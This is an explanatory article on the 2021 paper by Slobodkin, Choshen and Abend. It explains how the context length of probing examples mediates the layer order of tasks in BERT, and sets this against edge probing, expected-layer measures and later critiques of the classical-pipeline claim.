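# Which processing BERT performs first: the 2021 paper by Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend on context length

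## BERT's layers and the claim that they follow the classical pipeline

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It processes text in successive steps called layers, and many researchers describe these layers as handling grammar first and meaning later. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021), Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend asked whether that order comes from the tasks themselves or partly from how far apart the relevant words are in the test examples. They found that distance matters a good deal, since varying the mix of short and long examples can produce 196 different rankings of the same seven language tasks.

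### The model

BERT splits a text into word pieces, or tokens, from a vocabulary of 30,000, and assigns each token a starting vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer then produces new vectors from those below, mixing into each token's vector some information from the tokens to its left and right. The starting vectors, which researchers count as layer 0, contain no information about neighbouring words, so only higher layers can distinguish "bank" in a sentence about money from "bank" in one about a river. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) described a base version with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and a large version with 24 layers and vectors of 1,024.

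Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, without any labels for nouns, subjects or meanings. They picked 15% of the tokens in each stretch of text, hid most of them, and trained the model to predict the originals from the context on both sides. They also trained it to tell whether one passage followed another. If the model nonetheless holds information about grammar or meaning, it must have learned it as a by-product of these two tasks.

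BERT is an old model, but much of what researchers believe about grammar inside language models still comes from studying it. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on the syntactic abilities of Transformers, the family of models that includes BERT, and found that BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results.

### Probes and edge probing

Developers usually adapt BERT to a task by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on labelled examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so it does not isolate what BERT learned in its original training. To study that, researchers use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a linguistic label from the model's internal vectors while the model itself stays unchanged, or "frozen". If a probe can tell nouns from verbs using the vectors at layer 4, researchers conclude that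 those vectors encode the distinction in a form that is fairly easy to extract. However, as Graichen and colleagues point out, decoding a feature from a model does not show that the model uses the feature in its own predictions.

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) introduced edge probing in *What do you learn from context?* Each example marks one or two stretches of a sentence, called spans, and the probe has to label the span or the relation between the two. For example, if the sentence is about somebody eating strawberry ice cream, the probe receives BERT's vectors for "eat" and "strawberry ice cream", condenses each span into a single vector, and has to output the label for the thing eaten. It receives no vectors for the rest of the sentence, so any information it gets about the other words must come through BERT's vectors for the marked ones.

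This format lets very different tasks share one kind of classifier and one kind of score. The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed labels and wrong ones. The seven tasks of the 2021 paper all come from the edge-probing suite:

| Task | What the probe must name | Example | F1, word-piece vectors only | F1, mix of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constituent labelling | The type of phrase | "is a global brand": verb phrase | 68.4 | 86.7 |
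| Dependency labelling | The grammatical relation between two given words | "Atmosphere" to "fun" in "Atmosphere is always fun": subject | 80.1 | 95.1 |
| Named entities | The type of thing a name refers to | "Disney": organisation | 90.9 | 96.2 |
| Semantic roles | The part a phrase plays in an event | "Mary" in "Mary pushed John": the one who pushes | 75.4 | 91.3 |
| Coreference | Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | "Obama" and "the former president": yes | 74.9 | 90.2 |
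| Semantic proto-roles | Finer properties of a participant in an event | "Mary" in "Mary pushed John": aware of doing it | 79.2 | 86.1 |
| Relation classification | The real-world relation between two things | "pressure" and the "burst" it produced: cause and effect | 57.4 | 82.0 |

Tenney, Xia and colleagues reported these scores for BERT-base. The left-hand column of figures gives a probe's scores from the words alone, without context, and they are often high. BERT's layers add only about five points for named entities, because a word like "Disney" refers to an organisation in most sentences, but they add nearly 25 points for relation classification.

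Each example has one marked span in constituent labelling and named entity labelling, and two in the other five tasks. The examples for constituents, entities, semantic roles and coreference come from OntoNotes, a large corpus with several kinds of linguistic annotation. Dependencies, proto-roles and relations each have their own dataset.

### The 2019 experiment

Traditional natural language processing (NLP) software often worked as a pipeline. One program tagged the parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones found named entities, assigned semantic roles and resolved coreference, each building on the output of the one before. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, asked whether BERT's layers follow the same sequence. The "classical" pipeline is somewhat simplified. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical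 NLP Pipeline?*, recall that the pioneers of machine translation wanted each stage to pass as much ambiguity as possible on to the next. They add that the stricter picture dates from the late 1970s and early 1980s, and that its own proponents soon began to qualify it.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick used the seven tasks in the table and an eighth, part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels a single word, such as "brand", as a noun. They kept both sizes of BERT frozen and used two methods to measure which layers hold the information for each task.

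One measure uses mixing weights. A probe receives a blend of the vectors from all the layers, and its training adjusts how much each layer contributes. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they can be read as shares. The authors multiply each layer's number by its share and add up the results to get what they call the centre of gravity. In a model with three layers, shares of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for layers 0 to 3 would give a centre of gravity of 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 2.0. Each task has one set of weights, which applies to every sentence in its dataset.

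The other measure, cumulative scoring, is the one that the 2021 paper takes up. Here the researchers train a whole series of probes for each task. The first receives only layer 0, the next a blend of layers 0 and 1, the next a blend of layers 0 to 2, and so on to the top. The reason for stacking the layers in this way, and not testing them one by one, is that the information for a task may be spread over several of them. Each probe has exactly one more layer to draw on than the last, so the difference between their scores shows what that layer adds. Writing Δ₁ for the gain from adding layer 1, Δ₂ for the gain from adding layer 2, and so on up to the top layer L, the expected layer is

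expected layer = (1·Δ₁ + 2·Δ₂ + … + L·Δ_L) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_L)

The expected layer is an average of the layer numbers, with each layer weighted by the improvement it brings. "Expected" has its statistical sense, as in the expected value of a dice roll.

Suppose a model has three layers, and the probes for some task score 60 with layer 0 alone, 80 when layer 1 is added, 90 with layer 2 and 95 with layer 3. The gains are 20, 10 and 5, so the expected layer is (1×20 + 2×10 + 3×5) / (20 + 10 + 5), which is 55/35, or about 1.57. On a second task, the scores are 60, 65, 75 and 95. The first and last scores are the same as before, but the gains are 5, 10 and 20, so the expected layer is 85/35, or about 2.43. Someone comparing the two would say that the model handles the first task earlier.

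The sum leaves out the starting score of 60. Expected layer depends only on how much context improves the score and at which layers, so a task that is nearly solved at layer 0 can still have a high expected layer if the last few points come late. This matters for tasks like named entities, where the average covers about five points of improvement spread across twelve layers.

### The order, and sentences that depart from it

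Using these measures, Tenney, Das and Pavlick reported that the steps of the pipeline appear in BERT in the expected order: part-of-speech tagging lowest, then parsing, named entities, semantic roles and coreference. Niu and colleagues have since questioned, on statistical grounds, how firmly the measures support this.

The order is an average over whole datasets, and the 2019 paper acknowledges that single sentences can depart from it. To follow individual sentences, it records what each probe in the series predicted as more layers became available. One example, in lower case as the model received it, begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits". Out of context, Toronto is a city, and the lower probes labelled it as a place. In this sentence it is a sports team, and "smoked" means "beat badly". The probe for semantic roles settled by layer 2 or 3 on labelling Toronto as the thing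 acted upon. The entity label changed from place to organisation only over layers 3 to 7, so the semantic role was settled before the entity type, the reverse of their order in the classical pipeline.

The predictions for a second sentence, "china today blacked out a cnn interview", followed the pipeline's order more closely. They changed from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5 and from date to organisation in layers 4 and 5, which fits a reading of "China Today" as the name of a broadcaster. The label for the one performing the action became a candidate only in layers 6 to 9.

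Tenney, Das and Pavlick took such cases to mean that BERT can revise low-level decisions using higher-level information. This already differs from a strict pipeline, in which a later program cannot correct an earlier one. They wrote that such revisions happen often, but two sentences are not enough to establish how common they are. Also, the changes from layer to layer are in the probe's predictions, and a probe cannot establish whether BERT itself ever settles on "city" and later revises it.

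Other limits come from the probing method, and Tenney, Xia and colleagues had set out several of them when they introduced it:

- The probe receives the correct spans as part of its input. A real parser has to find the phrases before it can label them, so edge probing covers only one component of each traditional task, and its scores are not comparable with those of full systems.
- A frozen model may contain information that becomes easy to reach only after fine-tuning, and a probe could miss it.
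- A task that looks semantic may not need much semantics. In relation classification the word "caused" between two marked nouns gives the answer away. The team tested this on ELMo, an earlier model that also produces vectors in context. A probe that had only ELMo's context-free word vectors and an unordered list of the words in the sentence recovered more than 70% of the improvement that the full model brought.

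If a probe can label many relations by spotting a keyword, the expected layer for relation classification, and so its place in the order of tasks, reflects where keywords become available as much as where BERT processes meaning.

### The inference in dispute

The claim spread more widely than its qualifications. According to Niu and colleagues, by 2022 the view that BERT handles syntax in its middle layers and meaning in its top layers was "widely accepted", including among people who only used the model for other purposes. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, still describe it as the "emergent consensus" that large language models reproduce a classic linguistic pipeline. Researchers also still apply the expected-layer formula to BERT. *Derivational Probing* (2025) uses it on separate parts of a sentence's syntactic structure, on the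 grounds that whole-task scores are too coarse to show how the model builds that structure.

Slobodkin and colleagues reaffirmed the measurements in their own experiments on BERT-base but disputed what people concluded from them. People had reasoned, roughly, that because the expected layers tend to rise from lexical tasks (parts of speech) through syntactic ones to semantic ones, the kind of task determines where in the network BERT processes it. Those who argue this way assume that the nature of the task is, in Slobodkin and colleagues' words, the "driving force".

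That would follow if the kind of task were the only difference that affected expected layer. But the tasks also come from different texts, and they differ in how well the words alone predict the answer and in how much the answer depends on distant words. In the edge-probing study, Tenney, Xia and colleagues gave a simple network ELMo's context-free word vectors and let it use just two words on either side of each marked word. It reached 80 to 90% of the full model's performance on part-of-speech tagging, dependency labelling and the core semantic roles (who did what to whom). It fell further behind on coreference, proto-roles and the non-core semantic roles, such as purpose or cause, and the team attributed the difference to long-range information. So the tasks that people call semantic are, to a fair extent, also the tasks that depend on more distant words, and a single average per task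 cannot show whether the kind of task or the distance explains the result.

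## How context length changes the apparent order of tasks

Tenney, Das and Pavlick had noticed that a task's expected layer depends partly on its examples. They attributed the low expected layer for named entities in BERT to the many entity examples that need only limited context. Slobodkin and colleagues pursued this idea in a paper at NAACL in June 2021. They measured how much text each example spans, then asked how much of the order would remain if the tasks had examples of the same length.

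Every layer of BERT can draw on every token in the input, so a word ten places away could in principle influence a token's vector in as early a layer as an adjacent word could. Researchers therefore have to measure whether distant words influence the vector in later layers than nearby ones.

### Measuring context length

Slobodkin and colleagues define context length as the length of the span that a model must at least process to make the prediction. Nobody can observe that directly, so they calculate it from the spans that the dataset marks. If an example has one span, running from token i to token j, its context length is j − i. If it has two, running from i₁ to j₁ and from i₂ to j₂, then

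context length = max(j₁, j₂) − min(i₁, i₂)

This is the distance from the start of the first span to the end of the last one. A single word therefore has context length 0, and two neighbouring words have context length 1. Here is the calculation for some of the sample sentences that Tenney, Xia and colleagues give for the edge-probing tasks, counting in whole words:

| Task | Marked spans | Context length |
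|---|---|---|
| Named entities | "Disney" | 0 |
| Semantic proto-roles | "It" and "endorsed", which are neighbours | 1 |
| Constituent labelling | "is a global brand" | 3 |
| Dependency labelling | "Atmosphere" and "fun" in "Atmosphere is always fun" | 3 |
| Semantic roles | "The important thing about Disney" and the next word, "is" | 5 |
| Relation classification | "burst" and "pressure" in "burst has been caused by water hammer pressure" | 7 |

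The measure is easy to compute, but it can differ a good deal from the context that a prediction requires. In the "smoked toronto" sentence from the 2019 study, the marked span is the single word "toronto", so the context length is 0, as for "Disney". But the correct label depends on words like "smoked" and "playoffs", which are at a distance of 4 from each other.

The error can also go the other way. The word "the" is nearly always a determiner, so a probe can label its dependency on a noun from "the" alone, however many adjectives separate the two.

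Comparing tasks with one span and tasks with two raises a further difficulty. An entity of context length 4 is a five-word name, and the probe receives BERT's vectors for all five words. A dependency of context length 4 consists of two words with three others between them, and the probe receives vectors only for those two words. Context length therefore measures the size of the name being labelled in the first case, but mostly the distance between the words BERT has to relate in the second. This matters for the paper's main illustration, which compares these two tasks.

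### Why the authors call it a mediator

A mediator is a variable on the causal path between two others. In this case the paths are:

```
task → context length → expected layer
task → expected layer
```

The task influences context length, because coreference often connects expressions at opposite ends of a sentence, while most names are only a few words long. Context length may in turn influence the layer at which the probes start to succeed. A second path, directly from the task to its expected layer, represents everything else about the task that affects that layer.

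The standard treatment of such diagrams comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) uses the example of a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis. Pregnancy also encourages thrombosis, so the pill may raise the risk directly while lowering it through the mediator, pregnancy, which it prevents. If researchers compared women who take the pill with women who do not, they would measure the sum of the two effects. That sum would differ between populations with different pregnancy rates, even if the pill acted on the body in the same way everywhere.

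The unadjusted difference between two tasks' expected layers is the sum of a direct effect and an effect that runs through context length, and it can change when researchers probe with another dataset. People who held that BERT handles coreference late because coreference is semantic were making a claim about the direct effect, but their evidence was the sum of both effects.

Distance is arguably part of what defines coreference, so removing it could distort the comparison. If the aim is to learn at which layer BERT resolves typical coreference links, their typical length should count. But the mix of lengths also depends on the corpus and the annotation rules, which have little to do with whether a task is syntactic or semantic. The direct path also reflects more than the "nature of the task", including each dataset's vocabulary and label set, and any shortcut that lets a probe guess the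 answer from a keyword.

### Does expected layer rise with length?

For each of the seven tasks, Slobodkin and colleagues trained the usual series of probes on all the training data, regardless of context length. They sorted examples by context length only at test time, into ranges of 0 to 2, 3 to 5, 6 to 8, and 9 or more tokens. They could then calculate a separate expected layer for each range.

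Sorting the examples only at test time lets the same probes label short and long ones. With separate probes for each range, a difference in expected layer might have come from one range having more training data. But a probe trained mostly on short examples may have adapted to them, and may do worse on long ones for reasons unrelated to where BERT stores the information.

Dataset size also limits how finely anyone can split the data. According to Tenney, Xia and colleagues, the test set for constituents has about 191,000 items to label, but the one for proto-roles has only about 1,100. Even with the whole proto-role test set, the 95% confidence interval for a score is about one F1 point either way, while all of BERT's layers together improve the score by only about seven points. With a quarter of the examples, the interval would be roughly twice as wide. The values for single ranges are therefore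 much less certain for proto-roles than for constituents.

In their first experiment, Slobodkin and colleagues computed the expected layer using only examples within a context-length limit, then raised the limit step by step. The expected layer rose with the limit for coreference, semantic roles, dependency labelling and relation classification, all of which have two marked spans. Since the short examples stay in the test set each time the limit goes up, the rise must come from the added longer examples, and the difference between short and long examples on their own must be larger than the rise in the average.

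The rest of the argument depends on this result, because if expected layer did not change with length, it would not matter that tasks have different mixtures of lengths. Tenney, Xia and colleagues had earlier broken down dependency labelling by distance for ELMo, and found that the score fell by only 7 F1 points between adjacent words and words with eight others between them. But they measured how well a probe does with access to the whole model, and a model can label distant pairs almost as well as near ones and still need more layers to do it.

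### How the order of two tasks can reverse

Within every length range, dependency labelling has a lower expected layer than named entity labelling, which suggests that BERT handles dependencies earlier. But the order reversed when Slobodkin and colleagues compared dependencies of length 9 or more with entities of length 3 to 5. An appendix to the paper shows that the order of semantic roles and constituents can be reversed in the same way.

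Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend chose these distributions to show the effect. No ordinary dataset contains only dependencies that stretch over nine tokens or more; the short sentence about the atmosphere, for example, contains none. The experiment shows that the order of tasks can reverse with BERT's actual expected layers, but not how often this would happen with the datasets researchers normally use.

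Suppose there are only two ranges of context length, short and long, and context improves the probe's score by the same total amount in both. (In real data the gains can differ, which changes how the average works out.) A task's overall expected layer is then the average of its values for the two ranges, weighted by the share of examples in each.

| Task | Expected layer, short | Expected layer, long | Share of short examples | Overall expected layer |
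|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labelling | 3.0 | 5.0 | 10% | 4.8 |
| Named entities | 3.5 | 5.5 | 90% | 3.7 |

The average layer is 0.1 × 3.0 + 0.9 × 5.0 = 4.8 for dependencies and 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 3.7 for entities. Dependencies are half a layer lower than entities for both short and long examples, but 1.1 layers higher overall. This is because 90% of the dependency examples are long and 90% of the entity examples are short, so the gap between the overall averages largely reflects the difference in length.

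Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* traces the observation to Karl Pearson in 1899 and George Yule in 1903. In a familiar medical example, a treatment looks good for men and for women separately but not for patients as a whole. The numbers are all correct, but it is a mistake to read the overall difference as the effect of the treatment or, here, of the kind of task.

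### Giving two tasks the same lengths

One way to correct for length is to ask what the difference between two tasks would be if both had the same length distribution. Pearl calls this the natural direct effect. For tasks A and B, with B as the reference, Slobodkin and colleagues calculate it as

natural direct effect = Σₖ [E(A, k) − E(B, k)] × P(k | B)

Here k is a range of context length, E(A, k) is the expected layer of task A within that range, and P(k | B) is the share of task B's examples that fall in it. The formula averages the difference between the tasks' expected layers across the ranges, weighting each range by its share of the reference task's examples.

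In the invented example, with entities as the reference, the calculation is

(3.0 − 3.5) × 0.9 + (5.0 − 5.5) × 0.1 = −0.5

Dependency labelling correctly comes out half a layer lower than entities. Giving dependencies the entities' lengths also produces this result, since it moves the dependency average from 4.8 to 0.9 × 3.0 + 0.1 × 5.0 = 3.2, while the entity average stays at 3.7. Entities appeared 1.1 layers lower in the table because the longer dependency examples raised the dependency average by 1.6 layers, which more than offset the true difference of 0.5 layers in the other direction.

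When Slobodkin and colleagues applied the formula to BERT, some of the differences between tasks changed a great deal:

- For one pair of tasks the difference grew more than fiftyfold. The change was 1.24 layers, so the two tasks must have started out almost level, within about 0.025 of a layer.
- For another pair it shrank by 86%, or 0.73 of a layer. That corresponds to a drop from about 0.85 to about 0.12, so most of what had looked like a difference between the tasks was a difference in length.
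- Some pairs changed places.

The fiftyfold figure exaggerates the effect, because almost any change is large compared with 0.025. Still, a shift of 1.24 layers is considerable in BERT-base, which has 12 layers, particularly when many of the tasks lie close together. These results are also stronger evidence than the deliberate reversal, because the formula uses length distributions from actual datasets.

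A limitation of the natural direct effect is that the order it gives can depend on which task's lengths are used, even though each calculation gives both tasks the same lengths. This doesn't happen in the invented example, because the difference between the tasks is −0.5 in both ranges. But suppose long dependencies had an expected layer of 6.0. Dependencies would then be 0.5 lower than entities for short examples and 0.5 higher for long ones. The natural direct effect would be −0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = −0.4 with the entities' lengths and +0.4 with the dependencies' lengths.

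The formula also assumes that no hidden factor influences both the mediator and the outcome, as in the simple models for which Pearl derives it. In real text, examples with a long context length tend to come from longer and more complicated sentences, which may be harder for BERT in other ways. The calculation could therefore attribute some of the effects of these other features to length.

### Comparing the tasks range by range

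The alternative is to leave the ranges separate. Pearl defines the controlled direct effect as the difference between two conditions when the mediator is fixed at one value. He contrasts it with the natural direct effect using the example of a patient who takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because aspirin is held at the amount the patient would take without the drug, which is none. To find a controlled direct effect, researchers may fix the aspirin at any dose they like, and at some doses the drug works. Similarly, two tasks may have nearly equal expected layers at the context lengths that are common in one dataset and quite different ones at lengths that are rare there.

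To measure the controlled effect, Slobodkin and colleagues compare the tasks' expected layers within each range of context length. They then let each task have any distribution of context lengths, independently of the others, and count the task orders that could result.

A task's overall expected layer must lie between its lowest and highest values for a single length range, whatever its mix of lengths. If the highest value for task A is below the lowest value for task C, then A comes before C under every mix. If the two intervals overlap, either order is possible. For example, if A can lie anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0, B from 2.5 to 4.0, and C from 3.5 to 5.0, then A must come before C, but B overlaps with both. This leaves three of the six orders possible: A-B-C, A-C-B and B-A-C.

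BERT's seven tasks can be ranked in 196 different orders by varying the context lengths, which is the paper's best-known figure. The pipeline claim requires that there be a single order. But seven tasks have 5,040 orders in total, so more than 96% of them remain impossible even when the lengths vary without restriction. Some tasks stay in the same order relative to others whatever the lengths.

The paper's sample ranking still puts constituent and dependency labelling ahead of the entity task and the semantic ones. If the only rule were that those two tasks come before the other five, 2 × 120 = 240 orders would be possible. The actual constraints in the data are different, since some of the 196 rankings may break that rule, but they allow a similar number of orders. That much variation is compatible with a rough tendency for syntax to come early, but not with a fixed sequence of seven steps.

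The 196 rankings are also not equally likely. Many require extreme mixtures, such as only long examples for one task and only short ones for another, and the count doesn't show how many would occur with natural text.

Slobodkin and colleagues recommend, above all, accounting for mediators such as context length before attributing a difference in layers to the tasks themselves. Of their two methods, the natural direct effect is convenient when one length distribution is of particular interest, because it gives a single number for each pair of tasks, though it is wise to calculate it with each task as the reference. The controlled effect is better when no distribution is of particular interest, or when a researcher wants to claim that one task comes before another regardless of length. A researcher who only wants to know at which layers BERT resolves the coreference links of OntoNotes as they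 stand needs neither correction and can use the plain expected layer.

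## What expected layer measures, and later tests of the order

The 2019 and 2021 papers give different explanations for the order of BERT's tasks, but both assume that a task has a place in the network, at least for examples of a given length, and that expected layer identifies that place. Niu and colleagues object to both assumptions. They do not cite the 2021 paper, but several of their objections also apply to it.

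### Late gains or spread-out gains

Tenney, Das and Pavlick judged the order by looking at the scores, so Niu and colleagues calculated how closely each of the two measures correlates with the pipeline order of the eight tasks. Expected layer has a correlation of r = 0.933, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The centre of gravity, which comes from the mixing weights, has a correlation of only 0.319, which could easily be chance with eight tasks (p = 0.44).

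The low figure may reflect the mixing weights more than BERT itself. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues point out in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) that a probe can give a layer a large weight just because the numbers in that layer's vectors are small. The problem is severe in XLNet, a relative of BERT, and milder in BERT.

The case for the pipeline therefore rests mainly on expected layer, which can be high either because the gains come late or because they are spread out. If each of BERT-large's 24 layers improved a task's score by the same amount, the expected layer would be 12.5. A second task with most of its gain in the first few layers would have a much lower expected layer, even though the first task's score also improved in those layers. The two averages alone can't show whether BERT finishes processing for one task before starting the other.

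Niu and colleagues argue that the last three tasks in the 2019 results (coreference, proto-roles and relation classification) are "not localizable at all". The layer that brings the largest single gain is among the first four for all eight tasks, and it is the first layer for six of them. Tasks later in the pipeline have their gains spread more evenly over the layers, and this pattern is nearly as regular as the rise in expected layer (r = −0.869 for the distance from an even spread). They conclude that a pipeline fits the data no better than a model that holds surface, syntactic and semantic information at every depth, with the semantic information more evenly spread.

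Even on that reading, the upper layers contribute a larger share of the improvement on semantic tasks than on syntactic ones. This suggests that BERT does most of its syntactic processing early, but not that semantic processing starts only afterwards.

Another problem is that scores sometimes fall when a probe receives an extra layer. If scores measured only the available information, this should not happen, since each probe has everything the previous one had. Tenney, Das and Pavlick suggested that the new layer adds distracting features, which the probe overfits. If so, gains and losses depend on how well the probe generalises as well as on what BERT contains. The formula also gives losses a negative weight. Suppose a probe scores 60, 80, 90 and 85 with layers 0 to 3. The gains are 20, 10 and −5, and the expected layer is (20 + 20 − 15) / 25 = 1.0. If the last score had stayed at 90, the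 expected layer would have been 40/30, or about 1.33, so the drop at layer 3 makes the task look earlier.

### Averaging layer numbers

The most basic objection from Niu and colleagues is that layer numbers are ordinal, like places in a race. The runner in second place may finish one second behind the winner and ten seconds ahead of the next runner, so we learn little about speed by averaging places. Similarly, BERT may do far more between layers 1 and 2 than between layers 11 and 12. Niu and colleagues call weighting gains by layer number a "statistical fallacy".

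This seems a little too strong. BERT's layers all have the same design, so a layer number is a count of processing steps, and an average number of steps has a clear meaning. But that average doesn't measure how much processing has taken place.

The spacing between layers can change which of two tasks looks earlier. Suppose task A makes half of its gain at layer 1 and half at layer 6, while task B makes all of its gain at layer 4. Their expected layers are 3.5 and 4, so A looks earlier. But if the upper steps are larger, and layer 6 should count as 9, A's average becomes 5 and B looks earlier. A comes first under any spacing if, at every layer, it has completed a larger share of its total gain than B. A researcher could check this condition before averaging.

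Niu and colleagues also tried a measure that uses only ranks. For each task, they ranked the layers by the size of their gains and calculated how closely that ranking follows the layers from bottom to top. A high value means the gains shrink steadily with depth. The values run from 0.659 for part-of-speech tagging down to 0.261 for relation classification, and their correlation with the pipeline order is −0.793. This measure therefore reproduces much of the order without averaging layer numbers. There are exceptions, such as coreference, which at 0.428 comes out slightly shallower than constituent labelling at 0.413.

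### A probe that chooses layers sentence by sentence

Niu and colleagues built a probe called GridLoc that learns which tokens and layers to use for each sentence, whereas the 2019 study used one set of mixing weights per task. They applied it to BERT-base with 20 random starting points and 30 rounds of training for each.

Niu and colleagues used ten tasks from a different suite, SentEval. Two are surface tasks, such as predicting the length of a sentence. Three are syntactic, such as detecting that two neighbouring words have been swapped, and the other five are labelled semantic in SentEval. They compared the layer that GridLoc selected for each task with the order surface, syntactic, semantic. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which also has a maximum of 1) was 0.503 for all ten tasks but only 0.134 without the surface tasks. Surface tasks do correspond to lower layers, but the syntactic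 and semantic ones are hard to tell apart by layer.

The 0.134 is weaker evidence against the pipeline than it appears. Three of the five "semantic" tasks are identifying a verb's tense, whether the subject is singular or plural, and whether the object is singular or plural. A reviewer objected that these are arguably matters of grammar, and Niu and colleagues agreed. If they are, there is no reason to expect BERT to handle them in higher layers than the syntactic tasks.

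GridLoc gives more direct evidence that a task does not have one fixed place in the model. The layer it favoured varied from sentence to sentence within the same task, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 2.4 layers, depending on the task. When predicting the depth of a sentence's syntactic tree, it attended to prepositions most strongly at layer 3.2 on average and to nouns at layer 7.3. Both are parts of speech, which the classical pipeline handles in a single stage.

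### What the objections mean for the 2021 paper

Slobodkin and colleagues also average layer numbers, and their results depend more on the spacing of layers than those of the 2019 study. They subtract one average from another and report changes such as 1.24 layers, which treats a layer as a fixed unit. Their seven tasks include all three that Niu and colleagues consider impossible to localise. They also find that expected layer rises with context length, which could mean that longer examples start to benefit from context at a later layer or that they benefit from more layers.

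The objections cast doubt on the paper's positive findings, such as the result that dependency labelling comes before named entities within every length range. They weaken its criticism of the pipeline much less, because the strongest evidence for the pipeline's order also depends on expected layer. If the measure is unsound, that evidence is lost, and if it is sound, the order of tasks depends on the lengths of the examples.

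### When context helps some examples more than others

The natural direct effect gives both tasks the same context lengths. Comparing it with the plain difference between the two tasks' expected layers raises a separate problem, because the two quantities weight the length ranges differently.

Let P(k) be the share of a task's examples in length range k, E(k) the expected layer in that range, and G(k) the total gain from context there, in points. Suppose the scores are simple accuracies. The accuracy on the whole dataset is then the average of the accuracies in the ranges, weighted by P(k), and the same holds for the gain from each layer. Putting these gains into the formula for expected layer gives

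overall expected layer = Σₖ P(k) × G(k) × E(k) / Σₖ P(k) × G(k)

Expected layer weights each range by its share of the examples, P(k), times its gain. A range where the words alone already give the right answer gets little weight, even if it contains many examples. The natural direct effect weights each range by P(k) alone.

The invented figures for named entities in the previous section gave an overall expected layer of 3.7, on the assumption that context helps equally in both ranges. Here are the same figures with unequal gains:

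| Range | Expected layer | Share of examples | Gain from context | Share × gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3.5 | 90% | 5 points | 4.5 |
| Long | 5.5 | 10% | 45 points | 4.5 |

Only a tenth of the examples are long, but they now provide half of the improvement. The two ranges therefore have equal weight, and the overall expected layer is 4.5.

If dependency labelling has the same mix of lengths and keeps its earlier expected layers of 3.0 and 5.0, with equal gains in the two ranges, its overall expected layer is 3.2. The plain difference between the tasks is 3.2 − 4.5 = −1.3 layers, while the natural direct effect is −0.5. These differ by 0.8 of a layer even though there is no difference in length to correct for.

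Length may therefore not be the only reason the natural direct effect differs from the plain difference. Unequal gains could account for some of the 1.24-layer shift in the 2021 paper and some of the 86% reduction for another pair of tasks. Measuring how much would require the gains for each range. A cleaner comparison would weight by share alone on both sides. In the example, the plain difference would then be 3.2 − 3.7 = −0.5, which equals the natural direct effect, as it should when the lengths are identical.

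This problem doesn't affect the paper's comparisons within a single range, which involve no weighting across ranges. It also doesn't affect the 196 possible rankings, because the overall expected layer still lies between the lowest and highest values for the ranges, provided that context improves the score in each range. The actual scores are F1, not accuracy, so the formula above is only approximate for real data, but the difference in weighting remains.

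### Small phrases, main verbs and distance

*Derivational Probing* (2025) looks more closely at syntax alone, combining expected layer with the structural probe that John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019. The probe learns to transform BERT's vectors so that words close together in the sentence's dependency tree have vectors that are close together. An algorithm then reconstructs the tree from the distances between the vectors, and the score is the share of links it gets right.

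The study used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia and compared links inside small phrases with the links between the main verb and the words that depend directly on it. In "The film received positive reviews from critics", the small phrases are "the film", "positive reviews" and "from critics", and the main verb, "received", is linked to "film", "reviews" and "from". The main verb's links had the highest expected layer in all four sentence types tested, in both BERT-base and BERT-large. BERT seems to assemble small phrases first and connect them to the verb later.

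The distance between linked words could also explain this result. In the example sentence, each link inside a small phrase joins two neighbouring words. The links from "received" span one, two and three words, so they are twice as long on average. The study does not compare links of equal length, so it cannot separate the effect of a link's position in the tree from that of distance. A natural next step would be to compare verb links and phrase links only where both join neighbouring words.

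An appendix reports the same experiment on GPT-2, which processes text from left to right. The two kinds of link had nearly equal expected layers in that model. Since the sentences were of the same kind, longer links evidently do not come later in every model. But a GPT-2 vector contains no information about the words that follow, so the results are hard to compare directly with BERT's.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of distance directly. They trained structural probes on BERT-large, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B and found that accuracy falls as the distance between two linked words grows. To rule out other differences between natural sentences, they also inserted adverbs between a subject and its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points.

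This is a much steeper fall than the 7 F1 points that edge probing showed for distant dependencies in ELMo, probably in part because the tasks differ. An edge probe only has to label a relation, while a structural probe has to identify which words are linked. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the structural probe tends to link words simply because they are close together, so some of the fall may reflect this bias rather than a lack of information in the model.

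They also varied how deeply a link is embedded in the sentence. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the innermost subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are next to each other, but the probes do worse on such pairs as the nesting gets deeper. Depth therefore has its own effect, and is one of the features whose effects the 2021 calculation could wrongly attribute to length.

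Diego-Simón and colleagues probed only layer 16 of each model. Their results show that syntactic links are harder to recover at that layer when the words are farther apart, but they cannot show whether distant links become available in later layers than near ones.

### The order in newer models

Li and Subramani (2026), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, studied 25 models, from BERT-base to Llama 3.1 8B. An October 2025 version, titled *Echoes of BERT*, covered eight English tasks and supported a pipeline-like order, with syntax in the early layers, semantics and entities in the middle layers, and discourse in the late layers. The version that appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026 instead covers two properties of single words: the word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural.

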